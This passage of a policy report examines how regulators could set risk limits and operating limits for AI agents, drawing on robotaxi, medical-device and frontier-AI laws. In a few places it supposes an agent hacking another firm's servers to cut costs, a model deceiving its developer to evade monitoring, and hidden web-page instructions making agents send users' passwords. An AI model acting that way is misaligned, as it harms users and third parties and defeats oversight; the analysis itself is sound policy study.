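American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo robotaxi driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The Austin school district counted about 20 similar incidents during the school year. Waymo changed its software in November and in December filed a recall covering more than 3,000 cars. The district reported further incidents after the change, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, opened its own investigation. The incidents in Austin had not injured anyone.

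NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not have revealed this problem, because passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. The district knew about it because its buses carry cameras. AAMVA has asked for public disclosure of traffic violations and near misses, which would help in such cases if the car detected its own error. A car that misjudges a stopped bus may not detect the error, so regulators also need reports from outsiders such as schools, police and fire services.

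Waymo had updated its whole fleet remotely before it filed the recall papers, whereas in an ordinary recall owners have to take their cars to a garage, and many never do. But a fix that reaches every car quickly can still be incomplete, and no one could know whether this one had solved the problem until the cars had used it in traffic.

The Austin district also asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, and the district had no power to order a pause. A pause would have been a sensible temporary limit. Waymo's overall injury record is much better than that of human drivers, so withdrawing the whole fleet could have made the roads more dangerous, while stopping for a few hours on school days would have caused little disruption. Permission that can be revised is much more useful if an authority can narrow it quickly instead of having to choose between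 a recall and a ban.

The UN rules may also need work on this point. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding to them explicit steps leading from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval. It also proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

### Software changes agreed in advance

A permission can also cover future changes to a machine. Normally, an American manufacturer must file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that improves as it learns from more data. Congress therefore authorised "predetermined change control plans" in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on using them for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and, once the FDA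 has authorised it, can make the planned changes without a new submission.

Under the guidance, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing each new version and releasing it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

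Suppose a surgical robot uses AI to recognise instruments in the camera image and keep them in view. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on video from more hospitals. The manufacturer could release a new version only if it recognised at least 98% of instruments in a test set it had not trained on, and at least 96% at every hospital. If a version failed, surgeons would keep using the old one. The manufacturer could not use this plan to let the robot cut tissue by itself, because that would change what the device is for and require a new application.

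If the plan let each version be half a percentage point worse than the one before, recognition could fall from 98% to 93% after ten updates, although every version had passed. This is the same problem as predicate creep among surgical robots, but it could happen within one product and much faster. A fixed minimum, as in the example, prevents this gradual decline. The manufacturer also has to refresh the test set from time to time, or its engineers may gradually tune the software to those particular images.

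A similar plan could suit self-driving cars. The Alliance does not want small changes to an operational design domain to require full recertification, and an authority could agree to some of these in advance, such as adding streets that resemble those already approved. In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested a looser arrangement to UN experts, in which authorities would supervise how a company manages its AI, including its data, tests and updates, but would not have to approve each updated model. This would be quicker and would allow improvements that nobody had foreseen. But officials would have to trust the company to decide well what to change and how to test it, whereas the FDA's method lets them know beforehand what may change and which test each new version must pass.

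## What present rules for general-purpose AI agents say about acceptable risk

As of December 2026, none of the main rules for general-purpose AI agents sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. The EU, California and New York leave the largest developers to choose their own limits, write them down and keep to them. Most of these rules cover the AI model but not the rest of the agent, which is the software that lets the model use tools such as a browser or a bank account.

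| Rules | What they cover | Status in December 2026 | Who decides whether a risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | Apply from December 2027 | The provider |
| EU AI Act, rules for models, with a Code of Practice | The most capable general-purpose models | In force, but the Code is voluntary | The developer, though the European Commission can challenge it |
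| California's SB 53 | The largest developers' models | In force | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | The largest developers' models | Applies from January 2027 | The developer |
| Singapore's agent framework | Organisations that use agents | Voluntary | The organisation |
| American work on agent standards | Security and identity of agents | In preparation | Nobody, because it does not address the question |
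| Paris Call | Countries and companies that signed it | Voluntary | Each signatory |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to the language of the older safety rules. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, which include those for hiring, education and policing. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must first design risks out as far as technically feasible, then add controls, then give users information and training. The residual risk, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

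This order of precautions is much the same as in ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, and it likewise sets no numerical limit. Article 9 does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. In practice it is usually the provider, because for most of the listed uses the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body.

Article 9 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late.

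Many agents will fall outside Article 9 even then, because the classification depends on what the provider intends the system for. An agent sold for general office work is not high-risk merely because it could sort job applications. A company that adapts it for that purpose becomes the legal provider and has to judge the residual risk itself. The original developer must normally help with documents and technical access, but the amended Act removes this duty if the developer has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. The company would then have no right to the developer's help in judging the risk of a model it did not build.

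The amendments left other duties in place. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), most of the transparency requirements have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments also put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore supervise an agent that a large developer builds on its own model, while national authorities would supervise a start-up's agent built on the same model. The amending regulation lists "agentic AI" under emerging technologies in a set of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but the entry creates no requirements for agents.

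### Risk tiers that the developer chooses

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, as ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer takes these steps:

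1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. For each, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin.
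5. It releases the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

The estimates can be words instead of numbers. A developer may call a risk "moderate", and the chapter doesn't ensure that other developers use the word to mean the same thing. It also doesn't require developers to weigh a model's benefits when they decide what risk is acceptable, whereas the FDA does weigh the benefits of a new kind of surgical robot. The benefits, including a developer's own revenue, can still influence where it sets the tiers.

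CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but must define their risk tiers beforehand so that they can't adjust them to suit a release. This protection is limited, because a developer only has to confirm its framework two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and may revise it later, including by loosening a limit. It must record how and why it made each change, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

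The developer also sends the AI Office a report, close to a safety case, that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. For agents, the most useful part may be the duty to update the report when a model gains new tools or its use changes materially, because a model that could only answer questions becomes much more dangerous once it can spend money.

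The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, and may not receive the full version until 15 business days afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or recall a model, and to fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether officials can judge the reports. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting backed a call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit when they published the chapter in 2025. Carmakers have also questioned whether vehicle authorities can assess safety cases.

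### Capability thresholds and rates of harm

Developers had begun to publish safety frameworks of this kind before any law required them. The frameworks generally require certain precautions if a model is capable of a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic's policy, for instance, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold concerns the speed of research and does not specify how often an Anthropic model may cause harm.

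Drawing lines this way makes sense because a developer can test before release whether a model can break into a computer network, but cannot observe how often the model's users will suffer harm. Some of the harms have also never happened, so there is no past rate to start from.

However, capability is only part of risk. Drone regulators consider a drone's size and speed, but also how many people are underneath it. A capability threshold covers only the equivalent of size and speed. The same model may be harmless in a test environment and dangerous with access to a hospital's records, but it would be in the same tier in both places.

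The developer also decides whether it has reached its own threshold, and can misjudge this. The independent evaluator METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York amended its law in March 2026 to closely match California's.

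The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model reaches them. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

Both laws are about catastrophic risk. In New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, this is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

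- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as theft or assault if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The second and third could easily describe an agent. But the figure of 50 only determines which disasters count, and neither law limits how likely they may be. Britain's HSE criterion limits the chance of a disaster of about the same size to one in 5,000 per year. If a developer estimated the annual chance of such a disaster at one in 100, it would have to publish a summary of its assessment, but neither law would by itself stop it from releasing its model.

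The definition also excludes harm that is large only in total. If an agent made a million separate mistakes that cost $2,000 each, the damage would come to $2 billion, but no single incident would be near the threshold. Vehicle regulators, by contrast, are mostly concerned with accidents that kill one or two people at a time.

The bill that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 went further than the final law. It would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Vehicle law uses almost the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the final version dropped the ban. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also contained a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable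 risk.

The objection about specificity is fair, but it also applies to cars. American law does not precisely define an unreasonable risk to safety, yet NHTSA uses the phrase to order recalls. NHTSA can draw on decades of crashes and past recalls to interpret it, while an AI regulator would have to start almost from nothing. New York senator Andrew Gounardes has tried to bring the idea back with a bill of 15 May, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It would have the state write minimum standards by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". If it passed, a regulator would for the first time have to decide what "unreasonable" means for these models.

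Until then, the states mainly enforce developers' own promises. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and violations include breaking the developer's own framework. A developer can therefore be fined for exceeding a strict limit it set, even if the same conduct would have complied with a looser one. This gives companies a reason to promise less, though public criticism of weak frameworks may encourage them to promise more. The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

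The states may never find out that a developer has broken a promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. New York has partly addressed this by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, paid for by the developers, that can write rules and will review incident reports.

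### Reporting incidents

All three jurisdictions have deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but they differ in what counts as one.

| | Events to report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
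| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its computing costs, and the agent breaks into another firm's servers and deletes a week of orders, causing a $3 million loss but no injuries. Under the EU Code, the model's developer would probably have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. In New York, the developer probably wouldn't have to report anything, because a loss of control is a critical safety incident there only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer would have to report if the model had deceived it to get around the developer's monitoring and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California defines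 a critical safety incident in nearly the same way.

This is a serious gap because small incidents are usually the first sign of a problem, as when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin. The EU Code does better: when developers report a serious incident, they must include any related pattern of near misses they have detected.

None of the three requires a count of the tasks agents completed, so officials could count incidents but not calculate the rate per task. The public will learn even less, because New York exempts the reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028.

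### Singapore, NIST and the Paris Call

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is one of the few official documents specifically about agents, and it is written largely for the organisations that use them. It advises them to choose suitable tasks, restrict which tools and data an agent can reach, and decide when a person must approve its actions, such as before an irreversible one. The framework also warns about automation bias, the over-trust in machines that the FDA fears in surgeons. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk remains after these measures and whether that risk is worth taking.

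The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. It covers how to secure agents, identify them and control what they may access, but not how much harm is tolerable. Such standards could make limits on agents easier to enforce, since a bank can refuse payments from an unauthorised agent only if it can tell which agent is making the request.

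International agreement is even further away. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, committing to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that it sets no common risk limits or deadlines, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Vehicle regulators have at least agreed to use a careful and competent driver as the standard, though they don't yet have a way to measure it.

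### Proposals to regulate agents by autonomy

Some researchers would rather regulate agents by how much they do on their own. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, borrows the idea from Britain's rules for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the person in the car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself. The brief argues that liability should likewise shift from users of AI agents to developers as users lose control.

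The brief proposes sorting agents into five levels based on how general their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and what outside systems they can reach. At the lowest levels, the agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is largely responsible for harm. At Level 5, the agent pursues open-ended goals with little oversight, and the brief suggests that developers might have to pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. This would give them a reason to build in controls, such as asking the user to approve large payments.

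Interface acknowledges that the analogy is weak because British officials must authorise a self-driving car before anyone can use it as one, whereas nobody authorises AI agents. The passenger gives up responsibility for a car that the state has found safe enough, but a user freed from liability could carelessly deploy an agent that no one had checked. Interface therefore argues that users should keep some of the liability, and raises the possibility of requiring authorisation for some high-risk uses of Level 5 agents. Without that requirement, the levels would help a court decide who pays for harm, but they would not help regulators decide how much harm to allow.

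*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is mainly worried about human extinction, and considers computing power a poor guide to that danger because agents gain much of their ability from reasoning after training. In the simplest version, if experience shows that all sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow 100. This resembles how a robotaxi company might widen its operating domain in steps. The limit is also practical because a developer can count actions without monitoring everything they affect.

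Osogami, however, assumes that each single action is harmless in normal circumstances, because developers can identify and remove the harmful ones. But deleting a folder is harmless if there is a backup and can do serious damage if there isn't, and counting actions doesn't distinguish between the two cases. A limit on the number of actions would also rule out long tasks, which are much of what people want agents for, while an agent could still empty a bank account in three steps.

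Under both proposals, an agent's level may change in the middle of a task, a problem that the levels for cars and surgical robots largely avoid. A carmaker decides how much of the driving its system does, and an authority can approve the car on that basis. The user of an AI agent can often switch off requests for approval with one setting, which might move the agent from Level 3 to Level 5. A regulator would have to classify each use of the agent or require the developer to lock the setting.

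## Whether a numerical target could be set for AI agents

A regulator could probably set a numerical target for the everyday mistakes of AI agents, such as deleted files and wrong payments. Popular agents do so many tasks that even a low failure rate can show up within days. The rate of rare catastrophes can't be measured this way, so a target for them would have to rely on expert estimates.

The argument for carrying numerical targets over from drones and cars has four premises:

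1. Someone can count how much the agent is used.
2. Someone can recognise the harm it causes and trace it to the agent.
3. Its past failure rate predicts its future one.
4. Its failures are independent enough for an average to be meaningful.

### Three days instead of eight years

An agent's use is easy to count, because the company that runs it can log every task. Suppose an agent completes a million tasks a day, and the regulator allows one harmful failure per million tasks. By the rule of three, three million tasks without a failure give 95% confidence that the agent meets the target. The agent would complete that many in three days, while a thousand cars would need just over eight years to support the EU's figure for road deaths.

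With so much data, the regulator doesn't have to require zero failures, a standard many good agents would miss. Over 30 days, an agent exactly at the limit would have about 30 failures, and one with half that failure rate would have about 15. An agent at the limit has about a one in 500 chance of having 15 or fewer, so a month is enough to tell the two apart.

The regulator would need the company to report its task counts, which current incident-reporting rules do not require. Some agents also run on models that anyone can download, and the developers of those models may not know how many tasks the agents do.

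### Harm that nobody notices

The three-day test works only if someone detects every harmful failure. Police record nearly all road deaths, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for years. If people detect a share d of the failures and the permitted rate is r, the number of tasks needed without a detected failure is

N = 3 / (r × d).

If people notice one failure in ten, the test takes 30 days instead of three. But nobody knows what share of failures people notice. An auditor could check every task, but at ten minutes each, three million tasks would take about 250 years of full-time work. Another AI system could check them much faster, although it might miss the same mistakes as the agent.

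Some harm also takes time to appear. An agent might write code today that lets an intruder into a company's network next year, and a three-day record would not show the intrusion.

Someone then has to decide which harms count as the agent's. The most detailed case for numerical limits on AI risk is *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It starts from a legal test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the AI model. On its own, this test includes far too many harms, because a widely used model contributes slightly to many events. The paper suggests that a limit could cover only direct effects, such as harm to users or harm by criminals who use the model, and leave out indirect ones, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs.

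Even the direct effects of AI agents can be hard to assign to a single agent. If one company's agent orders the wrong chemical because a supplier's agent gave it the wrong product code, both agents failed. A regulator could count the failure against both. This would be crude, but it would at least stop each company from blaming the other.

### Updates and copies that fail together

Past failures predict future ones only if the agent and its work stay roughly the same, but developers may replace the underlying model every few months. A company whose agent handles a million tasks a day can retest it after each update against a limit of one failure per million tasks. Testing against a limit of one per 100 million would take 300 days, and the company may have retired the model by then.

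The company could first give the new model a small share of the work, which protects most users but slows the test. With 1% of the tasks, the test would again take 300 days to support a limit of one failure per million.

Users also keep finding new uses for agents. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that an AI system can itself create new kinds of failure, for instance by satisfying its instructions in a way its designers never expected. An engineer can estimate how often a power station will fail from the failure rates of its generators and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for modern AI models, because nobody can divide them into parts with known failure rates.

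The premise that failures are independent is the weakest of the four. Thousands of copies of an agent run the same model, so whatever fools one copy will probably fool the rest. An attacker might hide instructions in a popular web page, and every agent that read the page could then send its user's passwords to the attacker.

Suppose an agent fails once per million tasks on average, but its failures come in batches of 10,000. At a million tasks a day, a batch would occur about once every 27 years. Three days without a failure would provide almost no evidence that the agent meets the limit, because an agent exactly at the limit would have a 99.97% chance of achieving that. To be 95% confident that the agent meets the limit, the regulator would need about 82 years without a batch. The agent would therefore lose its advantage over cars, even though its average failure rate would be the same.

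A company can make large batches of failures less likely by running different models side by side, or by stopping all copies of an agent when several report the same unusual event. A regulator that sets an average failure rate should therefore also limit how much harm a single cause can do.

### Tasks, hours, users or years

A target also needs a unit of exposure, and every candidate has a drawback.

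| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Companies already log tasks | A task may be one email or a month of programming |
| Hour | Familiar from aviation | A fast agent does more in an hour, so the limit is stricter for it |
| User | Tells customers what they risk | Leaves out harm to everyone else |
| Year | Limits the total harm | Says little about how reliable each task is |

A company could lower its failure rate per task by recording one long job as 100 short ones. The regulator could prevent this by defining tasks by their results, such as a completed tax return. The company could lower its failure rate per hour by letting its agents sit idle between actions. A limit on total failures per year is harder to evade, and it gets stricter as an agent gains users, since an agent with twice as many users has to be twice as reliable.

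Koessler and colleagues think a period of 12 months might fit companies' planning, but they point out that it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also warn that limits on separate risks add up. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast from rocket launches. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. An AI regulator with separate limits for theft, data loss and fraud would also have to check that the total risk they allow is tolerable.

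A count of failures gives a lost holiday photo the same weight as an emptied bank account. The regulator could limit the average loss in dollars instead, but rare disasters may account for most of that average. Suppose one task in 1,000 causes a loss of $100, and one in 100 million causes a loss of $1 billion. Small failures would then cost an average of 10 cents per task, and disasters would cost $10. A three-day record of three million tasks would have a 3% chance of including a disaster, so it would nearly always leave out about 99% of the expected loss.

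The best target would probably combine a maximum rate per task for each common type of harm, such as wrong payments, with an annual limit on harm that affects many people at once.

### Which human would an agent have to match?

Vehicle regulators avoid some of these choices by comparing the vehicle with a human driver, but an agent may do a company's accounts, repair its website and draft a lease, and no single person is good at all three. The regulator could require an agent to match a competent professional in each field, but it would then need a separate standard for every profession. It could also compare the agent with whoever would otherwise do the work. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with an agent that is worse than a lawyer but better than the tenant, just as a ship's crew without a surgeon might accept a surgical robot that a city hospital would refuse.

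Employers seldom record how often their staff make mistakes, so researchers would have to measure it. If accountants made ten harmful errors in 1,000 sample tasks, their true rate would probably be between five and 18 per 1,000. This is precise enough to compare how often accountants and agents make common errors. Testing an agent is cheap, but measuring human errors as rare as one per million would require people to do millions of tasks, which nobody will pay for.

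Even an agent that matches a careful professional could increase total harm. If it does 100 times as many tasks at the same error rate, it makes 100 times as many errors. Some of those errors replace ones that humans would have made, but the rest come from work that nobody would otherwise have done. A regulator would have to decide whether the extra work is worth the extra errors, and can't do so just by comparing the agent's error rate with a human's.

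Developers already compare their models with different baselines, including human performance, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They call the difference "marginal risk". Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes other companies' AI systems, each company could argue that its own model adds little risk because its rivals are just as reckless, and the total risk would keep growing.

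### Catastrophes leave no record to count

If a regulator adopted HSE's limit of one disaster in 5,000 years, it would take 15,000 years without a disaster to show that AI agents meet it. Counting tasks instead of years doesn't help much, because a billion successful flight bookings are hardly evidence about what an agent would do for someone who wanted to cut off a city's electricity. Testing agents this way could also cause the kind of disaster the limit is meant to prevent.

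A ceiling on catastrophic risk would therefore apply to an estimate rather than a measured rate. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with signatories around the world, calls for clear and verifiable thresholds for universally unacceptable risks. But most existing thresholds are stated in words or refer only to what a model can do. For example, a ban on "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon doesn't specify how much help is too much.

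*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that anyone who states a probability of catastrophe must specify the event, the circumstances of use, the period and the evidence. Without these details, a limit of one in 10,000 could mean very different things. If the limit applied to each developer each year, ten developers at the limit would together create a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, or nearly 10% over a century.

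Ceilings in other industries vary too widely for copying one to settle the matter. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. They list two other ways to choose a level: looking at what risks people already accept, as Starr did, and weighing costs against benefits. Shipping regulators weighed costs against benefits using aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, with companies' revenue as the measure of benefit. The same method would undervalue AI, because much of the benefit of a scientific discovery never appears in the developer's revenue.

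### Estimating risk in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have adapted a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Assessors go through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and imagine how each could lead to harm. They break each scenario into steps and estimate the chance of each step, given the ones before it. A simple scenario might have three:

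P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(someone misuses it) × P(misuse causes harm).

They then assign the result a severity level and a likelihood level. The six severity levels start at one death or $10 million in damage and end at 500 million deaths. Most of the nine likelihood levels span a factor of ten. A table gives a risk level from 0 to 9 for each combination of severity and likelihood.

With bands, nobody has to claim to know the exact chance of an unprecedented event, but the bands are very wide. A scenario gets level 5 if it involves at least 20 deaths and has a chance above one in ten, or if it involves at least 3.5 million deaths and has a chance between one in a million and one in 100,000. Across these two cases, expected deaths (deaths multiplied by likelihood) range from two to about 5,000.

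When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning, and the team keeps the highest estimate that still seems justified. The summary reports the highest level across all scenarios. This makes it hard to overlook a serious danger, but a system with 20 scenarios at level 7 gets the same overall score as a system with only one. Wisakanto and colleagues leave decision-makers to decide which level is too high.

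### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, tries to estimate actual amounts of damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected annual damage from one type of attack by multiplying four factors. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 100 | 150 |
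| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 100 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $90 million |

The figures without AI come mostly from past attacks. For the figures with AI, experts look at a test task and estimate each factor, assuming criminals have an AI model that can do tasks up to that difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the total damage.

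Errors in the factors multiply too. If each of the four figures for the case with AI could be half or double its true value, the real damage could be anywhere from about $6 million to $1.4 billion.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine such models. The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part and nine agreed, enough to cover one scenario, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model play five different experts.

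In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransom scenario, where the team could compare the two methods, human and simulated experts mostly agreed on probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimated increases in total damage could differ more than tenfold. The team recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, which is right given such a gap.

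Murray and colleagues write that the method probably underestimates total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and that it ignores some links between factors. For example, more criminals might join in once attacks succeed more often. The method also fits misuse by people better than failures by an agent acting on its own, because there is no pre-AI record of such failures to start from.

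### A dollar figure and the trigger that replaced it

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to compare AI companies' safety thresholds. It estimates that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that open access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add about $68 billion a year. To bring the added cost below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what open access would give them.

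The $1 billion is California's threshold for a single incident, whereas most of the $68 billion comes from many small frauds. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference.

They also say their inputs are their own assumptions, chosen for illustration. For instance, they assumed that AI does nothing to help defenders, though it can find and fix the same flaws that criminals exploit. If AI cancelled out all the added harm from simple attacks such as phishing, about $18 billion of added harm would remain. Open access would therefore still exceed $1 billion even if that one assumption were badly wrong. Whether access for vetted customers would be safe enough depends much more on the inputs. For biological weapons, the team found too little evidence to propose any figure.

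For cyberattacks, they recommend requiring extra safeguards once a model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network without help, within a fixed computing budget. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. No model tested before 2026 had reached it. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI added safeguards because its policy called for them, while Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. A common threshold would have required both companies to add safeguards.

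Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar approach in 2024. They wanted companies to define how much risk is too much, use that limit to decide which capabilities call for more safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. They argued that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them until estimation methods improve, and that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit.

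### Is a bad number better than none?

The main objection to all these methods is false precision. A figure such as $68 billion looks measured but depends on guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten. EASA's reliability limits for drones also relied on guesses, but EASA could at least expect accident data to correct them. Koessler and colleagues add that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the uncertainty makes this easy. They suggest having regulators check the estimates, or having a different assessor estimate each step of a scenario so that nobody can adjust an answer to get the desired total.

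They reply that companies accept some risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they say so. A company that refuses to name a number still makes that decision, but the public can't see it. This is a good argument for stating a limit, since a limit is how much risk a society will tolerate and doesn't have to be a prediction, but it is a weaker argument for trusting any particular estimate of whether a model meets the limit.

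Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words such as "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't rise, someone has to find the mistake. This helps in checking estimates for ransom attacks, which happen often, but hardly helps for catastrophes. If a developer puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 and the truth is one in 1,000, there is still a 99% chance that nothing will happen in the next ten years to reveal the error.

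A ceiling on catastrophic risk would also need a rule for combining experts' estimates. Suppose the ceiling is one in 10,000 per year, and three experts put a model's risk at one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The middle estimate just meets the ceiling. The average, about one in 2,700, is almost four times the ceiling. The highest estimate, which Wisakanto and colleagues would use if it seemed justified, is ten times the ceiling. The regulator should choose the rule before it sees the estimates, so that nobody can pick a rule to get the result they want.

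## Whether operating limits could be set for AI agents

Operating limits carry over to AI agents more easily than numerical targets do, because a company can restrict what an agent is able to do without knowing how often it fails. If a shop's agent can pay out at most $3,000 a day, its wrong payments can't exceed that amount in a day, even if hundreds of them have the same cause. But such limits suit an agent with one job better than a general-purpose one, and their reliability depends on the mechanism that enforces them.

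### What takes the place of roads and weather

A self-driving car's operational design domain (ODD) mostly lists physical conditions, whereas most of the conditions for a software agent concern access. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's "action-space", or what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, or how much it decides for itself when pursuing a goal. A company or regulator could limit either.

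| What to limit | Example | Nearest equivalent in older rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | May search orders but not the web | Road types open to a car |
| Permissions | May read a record but not change it | Ban on changing lanes |
| Accounts and data | Only the current customer's account | Geographical area |
| Spending | At most $100 per payment | Maximum speed |
| Reversibility | May archive files but not delete them | Keeping a drone over empty land |
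| Duration | Must stop for a person's approval after an hour | None |
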